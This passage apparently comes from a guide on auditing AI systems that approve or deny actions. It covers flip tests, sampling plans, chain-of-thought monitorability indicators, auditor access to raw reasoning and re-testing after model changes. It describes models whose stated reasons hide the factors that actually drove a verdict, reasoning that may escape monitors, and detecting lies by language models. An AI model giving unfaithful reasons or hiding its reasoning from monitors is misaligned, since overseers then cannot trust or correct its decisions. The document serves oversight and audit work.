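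A factor that the approver never cites is harder to find, because nobody can search the explanations for it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such factors in decisions on job applications, loans and university admissions. A language model read 30 applications for each task and suggested attributes that might matter, without seeing any decisions. For each attribute, a model wrote two versions of an application, one that emphasised the attribute and one that played it down or left it out. The model under test judged both.

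Only the pairs with different verdicts are informative. If an attribute has no effect, the changes should go in each direction about equally often. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here *b* is the number of applications approved only with the attribute, and *c* is the number approved only without it. If *b* is 60 and *c* is 30, the result is 10, and chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 0.16% of the time. An auditor who tests 20 attributes should divide the usual 5% threshold by 20, to 0.25%, because testing many attributes makes a false alarm more likely. The result in this example would still be significant, since 0.16% is below 0.25%.

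Religion was one attribute that passed, in loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4. The model approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence described them as belonging to a minority religion rather than a majority one. Over 2,500 applications, that is a net difference of about 90 approvals. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the verdict changed. In one pair, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version, but decided that good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other. A reviewer who ran a flip test on one refused applicant's religion would most likely have seen no change in the verdict.

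To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret preferences through its instructions, and the search found 85% of them. But the search can't find an attribute that nobody suggests, and rewriting an application may change more than the intended attribute. A quality check discarded 42% of the suggested attributes for reasons like this. Some uncited factors may also be legitimate. The operator of a coding approver should add attributes it suspects affect decisions, such as words in branch names. The operator can start by comparing denial rates in the logs, but requests that mention "production" may be riskier, so a difference in denial rates is only a reason to run a paired test.

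The results also varied between models. Signs of good English raised loan approvals in three of the seven models and had no detected effect in the other four. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about how its replacement will decide.

Replacing the model can change the reasons even when the verdicts stay the same. Suppose an operator reruns 300 old denials on a new model, which denies 270 of them again but cites a different ground in 60 of those. Both explanations may be true, since two models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. But users now get different advice, such as to make a backup instead of naming the branches, even though nobody decided to change the policy. The auditor should run flip tests on those 60 first.

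### A sampling plan

Denials are rare in some systems. In OpenAI's snapshot of its own use of Codex, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 actions, or about 1%. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 decisions contains about ten denials. If seven of those ten passed a flip test, the true pass rate for denials could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The auditor therefore has to sample approvals and denials separately.

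For an approver that reviews 100,000 actions a month, a reasonable plan might be:

| Group | Decisions in the month | Sample | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 300 | Flip tests and recourse |
| Approvals that are hard to undo or affect other people | 4,000 | 300 | Wrong approvals and missing reasons |
| Other approvals | 95,000 | 300 | Wrong approvals that nobody noticed |
| Challenged denials (also counted in the first row) | 40 | All | Reversals |
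| Fixed set of stored cases | Not applicable | 200, five runs each | Consistency and changes of model |

With 300 denials, the auditor can estimate a flip rate of around 65% to within about five percentage points. A sample that size can still miss rare failures. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so zero failures only rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after zero failures is 3 divided by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no failures.

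The auditor also has to weight the groups by size before combining them. Suppose the audit finds 15 wrong denials, 6 wrong approvals in the second group and none in the third. Weighted by group size, these results suggest about 50 wrong denials and 80 wrong approvals in the whole month, or 0.13% of all decisions. Pooling the samples without weighting them would give 21 mistakes in 900, or 2.3%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the third group, which could still contain up to about 950 wrong approvals (1% of 95,000) even though the auditor found none.

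Checking thousands of harmless approvals to reduce that uncertainty would be tedious. As a less laborious supplement, auditors can give the approver known dangerous actions in a test environment, much as Anthropic did with its human testers, and count how many it allows. This measures how often the approver misses dangers the auditors thought to include, but not how often such dangers arise in real work.

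The auditor, rather than the operator, should draw the sample from a consecutively numbered log, so that missing entries are visible. It is also best to take only one decision from each session, because an agent that gets a denial may try nearly the same command again. 300 denials from 100 sessions therefore contain much less information than 300 from separate sessions. A small benefits office with 200 refusals a year can check every one instead of sampling.

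### Measures to report

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions with a recorded reason | Where there is nothing to check | Whether any of the reasons is true |
| Flip rate, beside the rates for unchanged cases and uncited edits | How often the cited fact made a difference | Unstated factors, or whether the verdict was right |
| Consistency on repeated cases | Random variation | Whether a steady verdict is right |
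| Recourse: how often following the explanation would reverse the denial | Whether the advice would work | Whether people can manage the change, or whether the policy is fair |
| Reversal rate on challenge | How often a reviewer overturned a disputed decision | The error rate among decisions that nobody disputed |

The first measure is the easiest to manipulate, because an operator can have a model write the missing reasons afterwards. The auditor should look only at decisions that need a reason, and count only reasons recorded before the decision took effect.

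The reversal rate is the hardest to interpret. Suppose 40 people challenge denials and 20 of them win. People with a good case are more likely to complain, so this doesn't mean that half of the month's 1,000 denials were wrong. The random sample suggested about 50 wrong denials, so roughly 30 people with a good case never challenged their denials. A very low reversal rate could mean that the approver is accurate or that reviewers confirm its decisions without really checking them. The random sample helps distinguish between the two.

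The auditor should report the five measures separately, because averaging them into one score would let good record-keeping make up for false reasons. The auditor should also give the number of cases and a margin of error for each measure, and break the results down by kind of decision.

### Indicators for the underlying model

An operator also needs to know whether the model behind the approver writes reasoning that anyone can usefully monitor. Davies and Bearman, in the November 2026 version of their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe five conditions for this and ask developers to disclose an indicator for each:

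| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning, and needs to for complex problems | Access for outsiders to the raw chain of thought and to relevant details of the model's architecture |
| People can read the reasoning | Naturalness: a legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The reasoning matches the model's computation | Faithfulness: scores on several kinds of test |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection: the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor |
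| Reading the reasoning adds something | Uplift: how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone |

Faithfulness needs several tests, such as planting cues and altering or rewording the reasoning, because no single test catches every way it can fail.

The five indicators came from a list of 21 candidates. One author scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, whether a validated way to measure it exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily developers can collect it, and how likely they are to agree to do so. A second author reviewed the scores, and about ten researchers commented on the leading candidates. In most cases, the highest-scoring candidate for each condition was chosen. The main exception was architecture, which was added to the first indicator despite a lower score because a model might keep writing out reasoning while doing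 more of its reasoning outside that text.

This method favours what developers would be willing to disclose. Training that rewards or penalises the content of the reasoning got full marks for informativeness because it is the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning. It scored only 12 out of 25 overall because outsiders can't verify it and developers consider it highly sensitive. Davies and Bearman concede that they never defined the middle of the scale, so close rankings are only a rough guide.

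The report then checks what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. None had reported the full set of indicators, although each indicator had been reported by at least one of them. All three fully reported uplift but only partly reported the other four. The report treats this as evidence that full disclosure is feasible. That seems fair for the test scores but is less convincing for access to raw reasoning, where a partial disclosure may be only a summary.

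Davies and Bearman want new figures every quarter or with every model release. They mostly avoid prescribing particular tests, so that developers can use the best available and have less chance to train for a known one. This makes results from different developers hard to compare, which is already a problem. For an operator, even good figures would be only a starting point, since a model can score well on general tests and still give poor reasons for blocking commands.

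### Who can see the raw reasoning

Developers of closed models usually withhold the raw chain of thought, so an outside auditor often has to work from the developer's summary. The auditor should treat that summary as another stated reason, because it may leave out the passage that affected the decision.

Davies and Bearman accept two grounds for withholding the raw text. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They therefore propose giving access, on clear terms, only to qualified third parties such as governments, accredited researchers, evaluators working inside the company and independent verification organisations. Several developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such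 access where that is proportionate to a specific purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would also give auditors incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied what they could see:

- To estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, they mainly needed more queries. Seeing inside the model helped little.
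- To detect a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input, they needed inside access. With only the final predictions, they did no better than guessing, however many queries they made.
- To detect lies by a language model, 100 examples with a view of one internal layer worked slightly better on average than 3,000 without. But the detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on, with a score of 0.67 instead of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing.

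The first two results come from tiny artificial models, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that an outsider with ordinary access and many cases can run most of the audit described here, including flip tests and searches for uncited factors. Such an auditor can't easily tell whether the company treats audit requests differently from real ones, but sending some requests unannounced through an ordinary customer account would help.

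Access to a model's raw reasoning isn't enough either. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether chains of thought were faithful. On five sets of reasoning by the open-weight model Qwen3, the judge's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. A detector that used Qwen3's internal activations averaged 0.75. An auditor who gets deeper access should therefore ask for the means to run tests, not just more text to read.

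Companies have begun to give outside evaluators limited access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November 2026 with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months to study, among other things, whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo Research may also explain publicly what limits it worked under. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

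The dispute is partly about publication. According to the sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both said that evaluators should have editorial independence, yet sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies fear exposing trade secrets, which can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risks. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks for evaluators to have full editorial control. It rules out evaluators that are owned by a frontier AI company or have other significant business with one.

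Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face hacking incident, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. An auditor of an approver's reasons should publish similar details about its own access, so that readers can tell whether it found no problems or wasn't allowed to look for them.

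### Re-testing after a change of model

A new model's written reasoning may be less informative than its predecessor's, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. An auditor should then stop relying on that reasoning until new tests support its use. If the reasoning is shorter and mentions fewer doubtful factors, just as many of them may still influence the verdict.

Before switching models, the operator should run the fixed set of stored cases through both the old and new models and compare the verdicts, the stated reasons and the share of chains of thought that are empty or nearly so. It should then repeat the flip tests and the search for uncited factors on the new model. With 300 denials from each model, chance would not normally produce a fall in the flip rate from 65% to 55%, but it could produce a fall to 60%. Vendors may also update a model without changing its name, so it is worth rerunning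 part of the fixed set every week.

Public tests can show whether a model has the problem generally. OpenAI has released data and code from its monitorability tests and added results for several older models, including o3 and GPT-5 thinking. Some of the tests use private or restricted data, but an operator could use the public ones to compare its old and new models if it can get their raw reasoning.

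If the new model's reasoning fails these tests, the operator can still use the model but should rely on flip tests and planted dangers instead of that reasoning. For decisions with clear criteria, the operator can also derive the verdict and the reason from explicit rules, as VERDICT does, and test the facts the model extracts.

The operator should also keep the old model available until the deadline for challenging its decisions has passed, because rerunning a disputed case on the new model may reveal nothing about why the old one refused.
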